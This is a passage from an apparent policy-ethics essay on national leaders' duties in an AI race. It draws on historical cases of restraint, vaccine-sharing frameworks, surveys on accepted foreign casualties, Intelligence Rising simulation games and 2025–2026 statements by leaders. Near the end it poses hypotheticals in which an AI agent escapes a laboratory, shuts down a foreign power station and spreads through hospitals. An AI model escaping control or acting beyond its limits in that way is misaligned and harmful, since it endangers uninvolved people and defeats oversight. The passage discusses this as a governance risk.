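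On 31 January 1950, President Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue (*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, 1950). He justified the decision by saying it was "part of my responsibility as Commander in Chief" to make sure the country could defend itself. A duty to defend the country is narrower than a duty to seek the greatest possible advantage, and Truman said the work would last only until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not mention the possible danger to people in other countries.

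He also did little to advance such a plan. Senator Arthur Vandenberg suggested telling the United Nations that the United States would suspend the project as soon as Moscow allowed adequate control. A press conference transcript from the Truman Library (1950) shows that Truman had no comment when asked about this on 2 February. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, neither government held back or raised the question with the other. Truman therefore never tried the secret approach that even the two commissioners most favourable to the bomb had recommended. A trustee's duty of care would have favoured trying it, since the United States would have given up little by doing so.

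The official first step was to find out whether the hydrogen bomb would work. The paper that led to Truman's decision, quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, raised the question of whether even this step would prejudge more fundamental decisions, which it probably did. According to a later Pentagon memorandum, Foster's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, Truman had also ordered parallel work on the means of delivering the bomb.

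### What the Soviet Union was doing

Supporters of the Super, the proposed American hydrogen bomb, had argued that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They were guessing, since according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until the Soviet test of August 1953.

The Soviet hydrogen bomb programme existed before Truman's announcement, but only a few physicists were working on it. In June 1948 Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, began helping to study whether such a bomb was possible, as the American Institute of Physics recounts in *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. In *The Race Accelerates*, Goncharov used Russian archives to show that senior officials had recommendations for a larger programme by mid-1949 but put off deciding. A special committee took up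 the matter within four days of Truman's announcement, and on 26 February the government ordered the development of a hydrogen bomb.

This sequence suggests that Truman's decision sped up the Soviet one, but not that Stalin would have held back otherwise. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* notes that Soviet leaders needed no persuading to build the bomb. Sakharov, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize as a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Moscow would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity and exploited it.

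The United States exploded a device of 10 megatons, equivalent to 10 million tons of TNT, in November 1952. The Soviet test of August 1953 released about 0.4 megatons and used a more limited design. In March 1954 the Americans tested a 15-megaton bomb, which convinced Soviet scientists that an efficient design existed. They worked out its principle within weeks and tested their own version in November 1955, so the lead Truman had gained lasted about three years. Goncharov judged that the two countries were by then level, with the Soviet Union ahead in some respects.

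Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tested its full hydrogen bomb in 1955. The United States would have detected the smaller Soviet explosion of 1953, started a crash programme and reached the same point between September 1955 and April 1956. A gap of a few months would hardly have mattered, because building a large stock of new bombs takes years. Meanwhile, the United States would have had many atomic bombs, including a 0.5-megaton design.

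York thought the Soviet Union would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958 without American tests to learn from. Goncharov's account partly supports this, since the American test of 1954 did drive the Soviet search. But Holloway reports that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the 1952 test, though York thought its fallout might have given them useful clues.

York's argument is fairly convincing, and it suggests that restraint would have been safe for Americans even if it had not led anyone else to hold back. Truman could not have known how the Soviet programme would turn out, but he knew that the United States already had a large atomic arsenal and would probably detect a Soviet test. Those two facts made waiting reasonably safe.

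### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, and would limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He asked the Pentagon for plans to dispose of its stocks, and in February 1970 he extended the policy to toxins (poisons made by living things).

American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s showed that biological weapons could work. Aircraft released germs that infected test animals across large areas. But germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons are also cheap, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, warned that by developing them the United States would show poorer countries how to get a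 weapon of mass destruction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep more of the programme than Nixon did.

In public, Nixon appealed to everyone's interests. He said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics, and that mankind already held "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". His speechwriter William Safire later recalled a blunter explanation: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The two justifications are compatible, because Nixon thought Americans did not need the weapons and so could protect outsiders without giving up much.

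The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation Meselson at first found plausible. Western governments learned how large the programme was only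 after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson later helped show that the victims had been downwind of the plant.

Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has written that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret weapons programme. Nobody has shown how much these reports influenced Soviet decisions, but such deception could easily make a rival less willing to keep a treaty.

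Critics can fairly say that Nixon's policy left the Soviet Union with biological weapons and the United States without them. Americans were also becoming more vulnerable to smallpox, since the United States ended routine vaccination in 1972. But stockpiling smallpox would not have made Americans immune to it. Vaccines and masks could protect people, and Nixon's policy allowed research on both. The United States could still threaten nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons.

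Americans also became somewhat safer at home. Before 1969, three workers at Fort Detrick, the Army's main biological weapons centre, had died of infections they caught in the laboratory, and a larger accident could have killed many more.

Americans were therefore probably no worse off for the restraint itself. Misplaced trust did more harm, because a government that believes a treaty has removed a danger may neglect its defences and spying. Critics who call restraint naive because of the Soviet programme have a good argument against relying on unverified promises. But to show that Nixon should have kept the weapons, they would also have to explain how the weapons would have made Americans safer.

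### Gorbachev's troop cuts, 1988

Gorbachev gave up more than Nixon did. In a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 people within two years, whether or not NATO did anything in return. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and remove 10,000 tanks in all from its forces in Europe.

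Gorbachev justified the cuts by appealing to universal human values, which he thought should come before class struggle. He also said that force could no longer be a tool of foreign policy and that every nation must be free to choose its own system. This came close to rejecting the exclusivity claim, though he believed his own citizens would benefit too. According to notes by his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, he had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the country was spending more than twice as much on its military as the United States, and that publishing the figures would discredit his whole foreign policy.

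The military risk was smaller than the announcement suggested. NATO estimated that the Soviet Union and its allies had about 51,500 tanks in Europe and that NATO had 16,400, so the Soviet side would still have had more than twice as many after the cuts. The Soviet nuclear arsenal was unaffected. Gorbachev was giving up the ability to launch a massive invasion, and that ability frightened Western Europe while doing little to protect Soviet citizens.

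Gorbachev's critics at home objected to the principle as well as the numbers. That August, Yegor Ligachev, a senior colleague, had insisted that international relations were still a matter of class, and that saying otherwise confused the Soviet people and their friends abroad. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, retired at the time of the speech. In June 1990 General Albert Makashov complained that the army was being driven, without a fight, out of countries that its fathers had freed from fascism. In November 1991 a senior prosecutor, Viktor Ilyukhin, opened a treason case against Gorbachev for recognising the independence of the Baltic states, but Ilyukhin's superiors quickly closed the case and dismissed him.

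By late 1990, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, and East and West Germany had united. That year NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that set equal limits on their tanks and other heavy weapons in Europe, so Gorbachev eventually got reciprocal limits. But the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and many Russians spent the following years in poverty. Critics also say that Gorbachev gave up the Soviet position in Europe without getting a binding promise that NATO would not expand.

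The troop cuts were only one cause of all this. The economy was also failing, and many of the Soviet republics wanted independence. Gorbachev's promise not to use force probably mattered more than removing the 10,000 tanks, because Eastern Europeans learned from it that Moscow would not crush them as it had crushed Hungary in 1956.

Whether Gorbachev betrayed the national interest depends on whose interest is meant. A Russian officer who lost his post and his country had good reason to believe Gorbachev had betrayed it. An Estonian, also a Soviet citizen in 1988, may have thought the loss of Soviet power was the best thing Gorbachev ever did. Ending the confrontation in Europe also made both less likely to die in a nuclear war. Gorbachev inherited the arms race, so under Coady's extrication morality, the test is whether he left it in a way that protected people. He did better at avoiding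 war than at protecting Soviet citizens from what came afterwards.

No voter had chosen Gorbachev when he made the speech, so neither he nor his critics could claim to speak for the citizens.

### Vaccine nationalism and fair priority for residents

During the COVID-19 pandemic, democratic governments openly favoured their own people. By early 2021, rich countries with about 16 per cent of the world's population had ordered more than half of the available vaccine doses. Canada had options on enough doses to vaccinate its population several times over. In January 2021, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization (WHO), warned of a "catastrophic moral failure". He said that 49 richer countries had administered more than 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses.

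Governments had some reason to order more Covid vaccine doses than they needed. In 2020 nobody knew which vaccines would work, so they bought several kinds as insurance. Leaders also thought their own citizens had the first claim. Joe Biden said in March 2021 that the United States would make sure Americans were "taken care of first" and then try to help the rest of the world. At the time the country held tens of millions of doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which its regulator had not approved. India was the main supplier to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, but it restricted exports that same month as its own cases rose.

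COVAX aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but had delivered only about half that by mid-January 2022. Oliver Watson of Imperial College London and his colleagues estimated in 2022 that vaccinating 40 per cent of every country's population by the end of 2021, as the WHO had wanted, would have prevented roughly 600,000 more deaths. Hoarding was one obstacle, but some countries also lacked refrigerators, health workers or people willing to be vaccinated.

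In "On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism" (2021), Ezekiel Emanuel, Allen Buchanan and colleagues proposed a compromise called the Fair Priority for Residents framework. Under this framework, a government may keep vaccines for its residents while it needs them to bring deaths below crisis level, provided it also takes other reasonable measures against the disease. After that, it must do its part to send vaccines to countries in greater need. The group set the threshold at the death rate in a bad flu season, because people accept that risk every few years without closing schools or staying at home.

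In the bad flu season of 2017–18, flu killed about 50,000 people in the United States, or more than 300 a day over five months. COVID-19 was killing around 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021, so under the framework the government was allowed to keep the vaccines it could use. By late June, COVID-19 deaths had fallen to around 300 a day, and the government should have been sharing most of its new supply. It should have given away the unapproved AstraZeneca doses even in January, since they were not protecting any Americans.

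Supporters of national priority object that a country is entitled to the doses of a vaccine it invented or its taxpayers funded. Emanuel, Buchanan and colleagues reject this. The objection is most plausible as an argument about who should profit from the vaccine or be repaid for it, which does not settle who should be left to die. Another objection is that a pandemic closes businesses and keeps children out of school, so a government should be free to vaccinate its own people until normal life returns. Their framework gives priority to preventing deaths abroad, though this is harder to defend when the harm at home is severe and lasting.

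The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Americans could halve their flu deaths with more masks and vaccinations, and it is unclear why their tolerance for flu should determine what they owe to Nigerians. A strict cosmopolitan, who gives everyone's interests equal weight, would send each dose to the person who needed it most from the start. Another problem arose when the Delta variant spread in the summer of 2021 and American deaths rose again, largely among people who had refused vaccination. A rule based only on deaths would have let the government keep doses that the people at risk did not want. The framework avoids this because it lets a government keep doses only if they are needed to lower deaths.

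Even with these faults, the framework is useful because it sets a limit on national partiality that outsiders can check. A similar rule for AI might let a leader seek an advantage only until the danger from a rival had fallen to a level that citizens ordinarily tolerate. That level would be harder to set than it is for flu, because people have lived through many flu seasons but have never lived beside a rival with superintelligence. The framework also covers only how to share a benefit, so it doesn't justify putting foreigners at risk by racing.

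### How far the cases resemble an AI race

Gorbachev's cuts were the easiest to verify, because satellites could detect tanks leaving and Western observers could see them go. A hydrogen bomb test was also hard to hide. Biological weapons were much harder to monitor, since the same equipment could make vaccines or anthrax, and the Soviet Union hid an enormous programme for years. AI is partly visible, since satellites can detect a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. An AI treaty with no more inspection than the Biological Weapons Convention would invite similar cheating.

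The speed of AI development makes restraint riskier than it was in 1950. The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's announcement to its first full hydrogen bomb test. York's argument for waiting and Smyth's point that holding back is easier to reverse both depend on a latecomer having time to catch up. If AI systems can greatly accelerate the building of their successors, a country that paused might be unable to catch up. A president could reduce this risk by pausing only the most dangerous work and keeping the computers, staff and security needed to restart it. But speed also makes racing riskier, because a government would have less time to notice a mistake and stop.

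Truman and Nixon controlled the programmes they were deciding about. Nixon could end the production of biological weapons with an order because the government owned the laboratories and was the only customer. American AI companies have their own investors and customers, and would lose money by stopping. The vaccine case is closer because private firms made the doses, and governments used contracts, subsidies and export rules to influence where they went. Governments could have made public money conditional on firms sharing some doses abroad. A president could similarly require safety tests or a limit on research computing from AI companies that want government contracts or access to public land for data centres.

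The cases differ most in whether a country could hold its advantage safely. Spare vaccines endangered nobody. Accidents with hydrogen bombs were a real danger, but people chose the bombs' targets. Biological weapons are the closest comparison to AI that might escape control, because germs could escape and kill people in the country that made them, as they did at Sverdlovsk. But Nixon could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Nobody knows whether nuclear weapons would also deter a country with superintelligence.

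Four cases can't show how often restraint works. These are famous and well documented, and other cases could suggest the opposite. Britain and France, for example, were slow to rearm in the 1930s while Germany prepared for war. None of the four ended in a global catastrophe, and nobody would be alive to study a case that had ended in human extinction. The survival of both superpowers is therefore weak evidence of how large a risk Truman took.

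The cases also don't include the hardest choice, giving up something a leader believes will decide the contest between the superpowers, as some people think AI will. Nixon gave up weapons he thought the country did not need, and Gorbachev cut an army that was larger than its rivals'.

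## Experiments and surveys: what people accept from leaders

If a president says that citizens want to win the AI race, researchers can check that claim with surveys. If most citizens would rather hold back, racing might still serve their interests, but the president could not claim to be carrying out their wishes. Surveys are less useful for deciding what a leader may do to people abroad. By the delegation argument, even 90 per cent approval would not give a president the right to endanger strangers to gain an advantage.

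### Leaders who share with other countries

In November and December 2020, Everett, Colombatto, Crockett and their colleagues ran an experiment with 23,929 participants in 22 countries, published as *Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders during a Global Health Crisis* (2021). Participants read the views of anonymous, invented mayors on dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic, then said how much they trusted the mayors.

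Two of the dilemmas were about outsiders. Some mayors wanted to keep protective equipment or a new medicine for the country's own people, much as rich countries later did with vaccines. One of their arguments was "We have a duty to protect our own citizens first". Others wanted to send the supplies wherever they would do the most good. Three other dilemmas were about harming some people for the greater good, for example by giving scarce ventilators to younger patients first.

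Mayors who wanted to share supplies abroad scored 4.5 for trust on a seven-point scale, and those who put citizens first scored 4.0. In the other three dilemmas, mayors who accepted harm for the greater good scored 3.4, against 5.0 for those who refused. Accepting harm therefore lowered trust about three times as much as wanting to share raised it.

Participants also voted on which of two leaders should control a group's donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. About 60 per cent chose the leader who wanted to share supplies abroad. After the researchers adjusted for demographics and for participants' own views of the policies, the estimate fell to 50 per cent, so in this test sharing gave a leader no clear advantage. Nearly half the participants failed a comprehension check on the voting task. The main results exclude them, but including them made little difference.

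The experiment measured trust in the leader, not support for the policy. Someone might want the medicine kept at home and still think a leader who would share it is less likely to steal from a charity. So a president who shows concern for outsiders need not lose citizens' trust, but this doesn't mean citizens have agreed to give anything up.

The overall pattern appeared in all 22 countries. The effect on reported trust was weakest in Israel, South Korea and China and strongest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. The effect on the vote was weakest in China, Israel and Canada, and the United States was among the three countries where it was strongest. These rankings combine attitudes to sharing with attitudes to harm, so the weak effect in China does not show that Chinese participants preferred leaders who put their own country first.

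Everett and colleagues point out that people might judge a leader who shares with a rival differently from one who shares with an ally. This seriously limits how far their findings apply to AI, because a president who offers China a mutual slowdown is making a concession to a rival.

### How many foreign deaths people accept

Americans look much less impartial when their own soldiers are in danger. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) describes a 2015 survey in which Sagan and Valentino gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news article about a war. In the story, Iran responds to sanctions by attacking an American aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the same number as died at Pearl Harbor (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*). The United States can then either continue a ground invasion that will kill about 20,000 of its soldiers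 or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill about 100,000 civilians.

*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* cites an earlier survey in which 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike to an invasion. When the strike used conventional weapons but killed the same number of people, 67 per cent preferred it to the invasion. When the nuclear strike would kill two million civilians, about 48 per cent still preferred it.

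Other experiments have varied the numbers. OpenGlobalRights describes an experiment set in Afghanistan, in which an artillery strike would kill 200 civilians but spare American troops from fighting house to house. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a new version of the Iran experiment, conducted with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024. This version varied the number of soldiers at risk from 100 to 40,000.

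| Scenario | Soldiers saved | Civilians killed per soldier saved | Share preferring the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, artillery | 50 | 4 | nearly 75% |
| Afghanistan, artillery | 5 | 40 | just under 50% |
| Iran (2015), nuclear | 20,000 | 5 | 56% |
| Iran (2015), nuclear | 20,000 | 100 | about 48% |
| Iran (2024), nuclear | 40,000 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Iran (2024), nuclear | 40,000 | 50 | 36% |

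Support for a strike falls slowly as the number of foreign deaths rises. In the 2015 survey, a twentyfold increase in Iranian deaths reduced support by only about 8 points. In the 2024 survey, more than a fifth of respondents would have killed two million civilians to save 100 soldiers, which is 20,000 deaths for each life saved. No fixed ratio between the value of a citizen's life and a foreigner's fits these answers.

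That makes it hard to use such surveys to set the weights that formal models need. In the earlier illustration where racing served Americans, it caused about 116 expected deaths abroad for every benefit equivalent to one American life. The closest figure in the table is 100, at which the public split almost evenly. But those respondents were thinking about an enemy that had just attacked them, and most of the people an AI race endangers have attacked no one.

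Americans are not unusual in these attitudes. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in four countries. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians, the British were the least willing, and the French and Americans were about equally willing. In every country, a majority or close to it would support a nuclear strike if it worked better than conventional weapons. All four countries are democracies with strong armed forces, and three have taken part in wars far from home in recent decades, so the results may not hold for countries such as Brazil or Japan.

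### When the wording changes the answer

The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery challenged the 2017 result. In their own survey, more than 80 per cent of Americans said that civilians should never be the object of attack, according to UMass Amherst, where Carpenter works. They also repeated the Iran experiment with legal and ethical cues added, and the result for conventional bombing of a city reversed (Carpenter, *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?*, Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019). Carpenter argues that support would be lower in a real war than in an experiment without such cues, because generals and human rights groups would bring up the Geneva Conventions.

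This is a good objection, though it helps less with AI. The law against attacking civilians is old and well known. A critic of an AI race would have to appeal to due diligence or the precautionary principle, which few voters have heard of.

Answers also depend on which options people are given. War on the Rocks reports that when Sagan and Valentino added a diplomatic deal to the Iran scenario, about 41 per cent chose the deal and 40 per cent the nuclear strike. Much of the support for the strike therefore depended on having no other way to avoid the invasion. People who say they would race might similarly have been given only one alternative, letting China win.

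Adding a worse option can make a terrible one look moderate. In the 2024 experiment, some participants first chose between the ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill two million people, and 28 per cent chose the strike. When they then learned of a second target, where a bomb would kill 100,000, support for using a nuclear weapon at all rose to 40 per cent. One participant who wanted the smaller strike admitted hating the thought but said, "it's kind of like a bargain". In the same way, a plan to race with a few safety tests could look like a bargain beside a plan to race with none.

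Approval after the fact is even easier to get. Fewer than half of the 2015 respondents preferred the strike that would kill two million civilians, but about 60 per cent would have approved of it, Sagan told Stanford News (2017). Some people evidently support a president's decision even when they would have chosen differently. If a leader starts racing and then cites favourable polls, those polls may therefore reflect loyalty, which is weak evidence that citizens authorised the race beforehand.

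### Why the same public can do both

The two kinds of experiment put foreigners in very different positions, which may explain why people trust an impartial leader in one and accept mass killing abroad in the other. Foreigners are patients who need help in the pandemic dilemmas, while in the Iran scenario they belong to a country that has killed Americans. Dill and colleagues found that a desire for retribution, along with a preference for compatriots, helps explain who supports harsh attacks. Similarly, in the 2024 experiment, participants with the most punitive views on matters such as the death penalty were almost five times as likely to support a nuclear strike as those with the least punitive views.

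People also seem to care about foreigners, but less than about compatriots. According to *Not Just a War Theory*, most Americans would risk some of their soldiers' lives to save a larger number of foreign civilians, but their judgements are heavily biased towards protecting the soldiers. This bias may not appear when participants are asked about sharing masks with other countries, because they don't know which compatriots would die without the masks.

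People's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* argues that 100,000 deaths and two million deaths feel much alike until people see them side by side, while the loss of "our troops" remains vivid.

An AI race could provoke either reaction. A leader who talks about China as an attacker puts citizens in something like the Iran scenario, while one who talks about Nigerians facing a danger they did nothing to cause puts citizens closer to the pandemic dilemmas. Both descriptions can be accurate, so a fair survey would have to include both. It would also have to mention that racing could kill the respondents themselves, a danger neither experiment covers.

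### Playing at an AI race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise that three of the paper's authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Typically, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team takes up to two policy actions and divides its research effort, in secret if it likes. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

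The three facilitators relied largely on memory, and they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the games. They therefore describe how often things happened mostly in words:

- When all research was public, companies almost always raced each other. In most games, governments raced through companies, for example by funding them, and in a large minority they competed directly.
- In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When the facilitator then asked each team in secret whether it would comply, usually at least one cheated.
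- In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. A few games involved nuclear weapons.
- No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though facilitators offered this choice in almost every game.

Some players paused development before reaching the most advanced AI, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

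The players knew more about AI than most people do. A typical game had 8 to 12 players, from groups such as AI companies, insurers, think tanks and university courses. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. About half of the games were in Britain. The breakdown of players does not list governments separately, so it is unclear how many officials took part, if any.

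People who worried about AI still raced when they played a company or a government. They may have felt that the role required it, as a supporter of compulsory racing would say. But the game's designers had already decided each role's purpose by setting conditions for victory, and no such rules define a real president's purpose. The game also ended soon after the most advanced AI appeared, so a team that waited at the last moment could lose its chance to win and never see the benefit of waiting.

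The facilitators acknowledge other biases. They designed the game, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results. They also deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. Most players were from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The game is therefore poor evidence of how seriously Beijing takes safety, even though the facilitators had the impression that players acting as China took it at least as seriously as those acting as the United States.

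Running the games made the facilitators more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the self-government of Western states. Their views changed because they had seen losing sides start wars to avoid domination. In the earlier models, such an agreement, if credible, would reduce *D*, what citizens lose if the rival comes first, and so weaken both sides' case for racing.

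The advisers in RAND's 2025 exercise were split, which shows that a scenario about Chinese progress does not make everyone want to race. But they were only giving advice, and it is easier to recommend trusting a rival than to be responsible for that decision.

### What citizens have authorised

Polls on AI give more direct evidence of what citizens want. According to Roussel and colleagues, 64 per cent of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for that position, but Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports the finding. They also cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

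Given these figures, a president cannot plausibly claim that most Americans have asked for a race to superintelligence whatever the danger. But the 64 per cent endorsed a general principle that does not cover what the United States should do if China refuses to wait. Someone could sincerely want every country to hold back and still want America to race if China raced. The Iran surveys are a good reason to take this possibility seriously, since most Americans also reject attacks on civilians in principle.

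A more useful poll would ask about particular policies: a mutual slowdown with inspections, a slowdown by the United States alone, and racing. It would give every respondent estimates of the danger and of China's progress, and randomly vary those estimates to find out how much they matter. If support for racing fell sharply when respondents were told of an estimated 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, a leader who had hidden that estimate could hardly claim citizens' consent or expect them to share the guilt.

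The same poll could include outsiders. Leaders who say that people abroad would accept the risk of an American lead rarely offer evidence, but such evidence would not be hard to collect. Everett and colleagues surveyed people in 22 countries in less than four weeks. A majority in favour in Nigeria would support the claim better than a president's assumption, although it would not prove that every Nigerian had consented.

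### Real crises and real leaders

People who answer these surveys don't have to live with the result, and their answers might change in a real crisis. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes a survey taken during a bombing campaign against Iran, which asked Americans with military training whether the president alone should control the use of nuclear weapons. The share who said yes dropped by 10 percentage points as events unfolded. The question was about who should decide, not whether to strike, but the drop suggests that support for giving a leader a free hand may not last once a real emergency begins.

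It is also unclear how far these findings apply to heads of government. Everett and colleagues studied how citizens judge invented mayors, and the Iran experiments tested members of the public. Presidents have intelligence reports, expert staff and more practice at hard decisions, which might make them less sensitive to wording. They also have less time and usually choose from options that others have written. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* warns that advisers could steer a president by the options they present, even without meaning to. A president deciding on an AI race could reduce this danger by having a second team, with no stake in the first team's plan, draw up the options for restraint.

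## What leaders said and did in 2025 and 2026

Leaders have begun making these choices about real AI systems, and their speeches and policies are evidence of how they understand their office. A leader can defend an AI policy by appealing to a duty to citizens, the threat from a rival, a deal in which both sides hold back, or a responsibility to humanity. In 2025 and 2026 American leaders talked mostly about citizens and rivals, while Xi Jinping and Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, talked more about humanity. Leaders rarely offered to slow down if a rival did the same, although formal models suggest that a credible offer of this kind could benefit a leader's own citizens.

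### The American case for winning

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's position on AI at an international summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He promised to keep the United States ahead and to put American workers at the centre of AI policy. He argued that when a large company asks for safety rules, a government should find out whether the rules would benefit its people or only the company.

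That is a sensible use of the duty of loyalty, but a rule that helps a large company may still protect everyone else. Vance said he was not dismissing every safety concern. About 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

In an interview that May, Ross Douthat of *The New York Times* asked Vance whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then end up "enslaved" to AI that China controlled. If that was his main worry, a pause that China verifiably joined would largely address it.

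In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which describes a race for global dominance in AI that the United States must win, just as it won the space race. The comparison leaves out most of the moral problem, because the people most likely to die in the space race were astronauts who had volunteered, while most of the people an AI race endangers have had no say.

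The plan calls for faster permits for data centres and fewer regulations. It also acknowledges that the inner workings of the most advanced AI are poorly understood. It recommends research on how to understand and control these systems, and tests for national security risks. These measures are worthwhile, and a government can take them without slowing down. But a trustee who admitted to not understanding an investment would normally wait for the research before putting in more money.

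By September 2026, Donald Trump had heard calls from inside the industry to slow down. On the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". *‘Under human control’* (2026), in The Business Times, interprets the post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says his reason was to preserve American leadership.

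Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins is harder to classify. He may have meant that Americans would be richer and safer, which would appeal to his duty to them. Taken literally, the remark means that being ahead is reason enough to race, which is close to the exclusivity claim. It also leaves out the risk, which was public knowledge by then. That month a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at 10 per cent, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Trump may have had good reasons to think this figure far too high, but citizens can't judge those reasons from the slogan.

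### China's two messages

Xi has appealed to humanity more plainly than any other leader whose country might win the race. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he called for shared rules and technical standards, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) recounts. He later said in Washington that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it "always under human control".

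Xi also wants China to have a lot of AI. A 2017 national plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The day before he met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi boasted to business leaders about how many large AI models and billion-dollar start-ups China had produced, as Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. This ambition is compatible with insisting on human control, because a government can require people to stay in control of AI without limiting how fast it is developed. Xi has not publicly proposed such a limit.

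China also gives up little by calling for international rules. It has much less computing power than its rival, so it has an obvious interest in rules that would bind that rival, and offers of cooperation win it friends. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at the Shanghai conference. But an offer can be both self-interested and sincere. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, for example, also served American interests.

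Since 2023, Beijing has required companies to register many public chatbots and submit them to security assessments, which takes time and money. The rules are meant largely to keep political content acceptable to the Communist Party. They show that China's leaders will accept some delay for the sake of control, but they do little to protect people in other countries, such as Nigeria, from a system that escapes during training.

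### The Washington summit

Xi's visit in September 2026 produced a little cooperation. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November and sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had focused on the incident channel in talks before the summit. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

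Such a channel could still prevent a war. If an American AI agent escaped from a laboratory and shut down a Chinese power station, Beijing might think Washington had attacked it, and Washington could use the channel to give a quick and believable explanation. The explanation would be somewhat embarrassing and might reveal some secrets, much as when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links. Both sides would probably gain, so agreeing to the channel doesn't show that either leader would accept a real loss.

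The channel also connects only two governments. If the escaped agent were spreading through Nigerian hospitals, neither Washington nor Beijing would have promised to warn Nigeria. The duty to notify in the International Court of Justice's climate opinion could cover Nigeria if it applied to AI.

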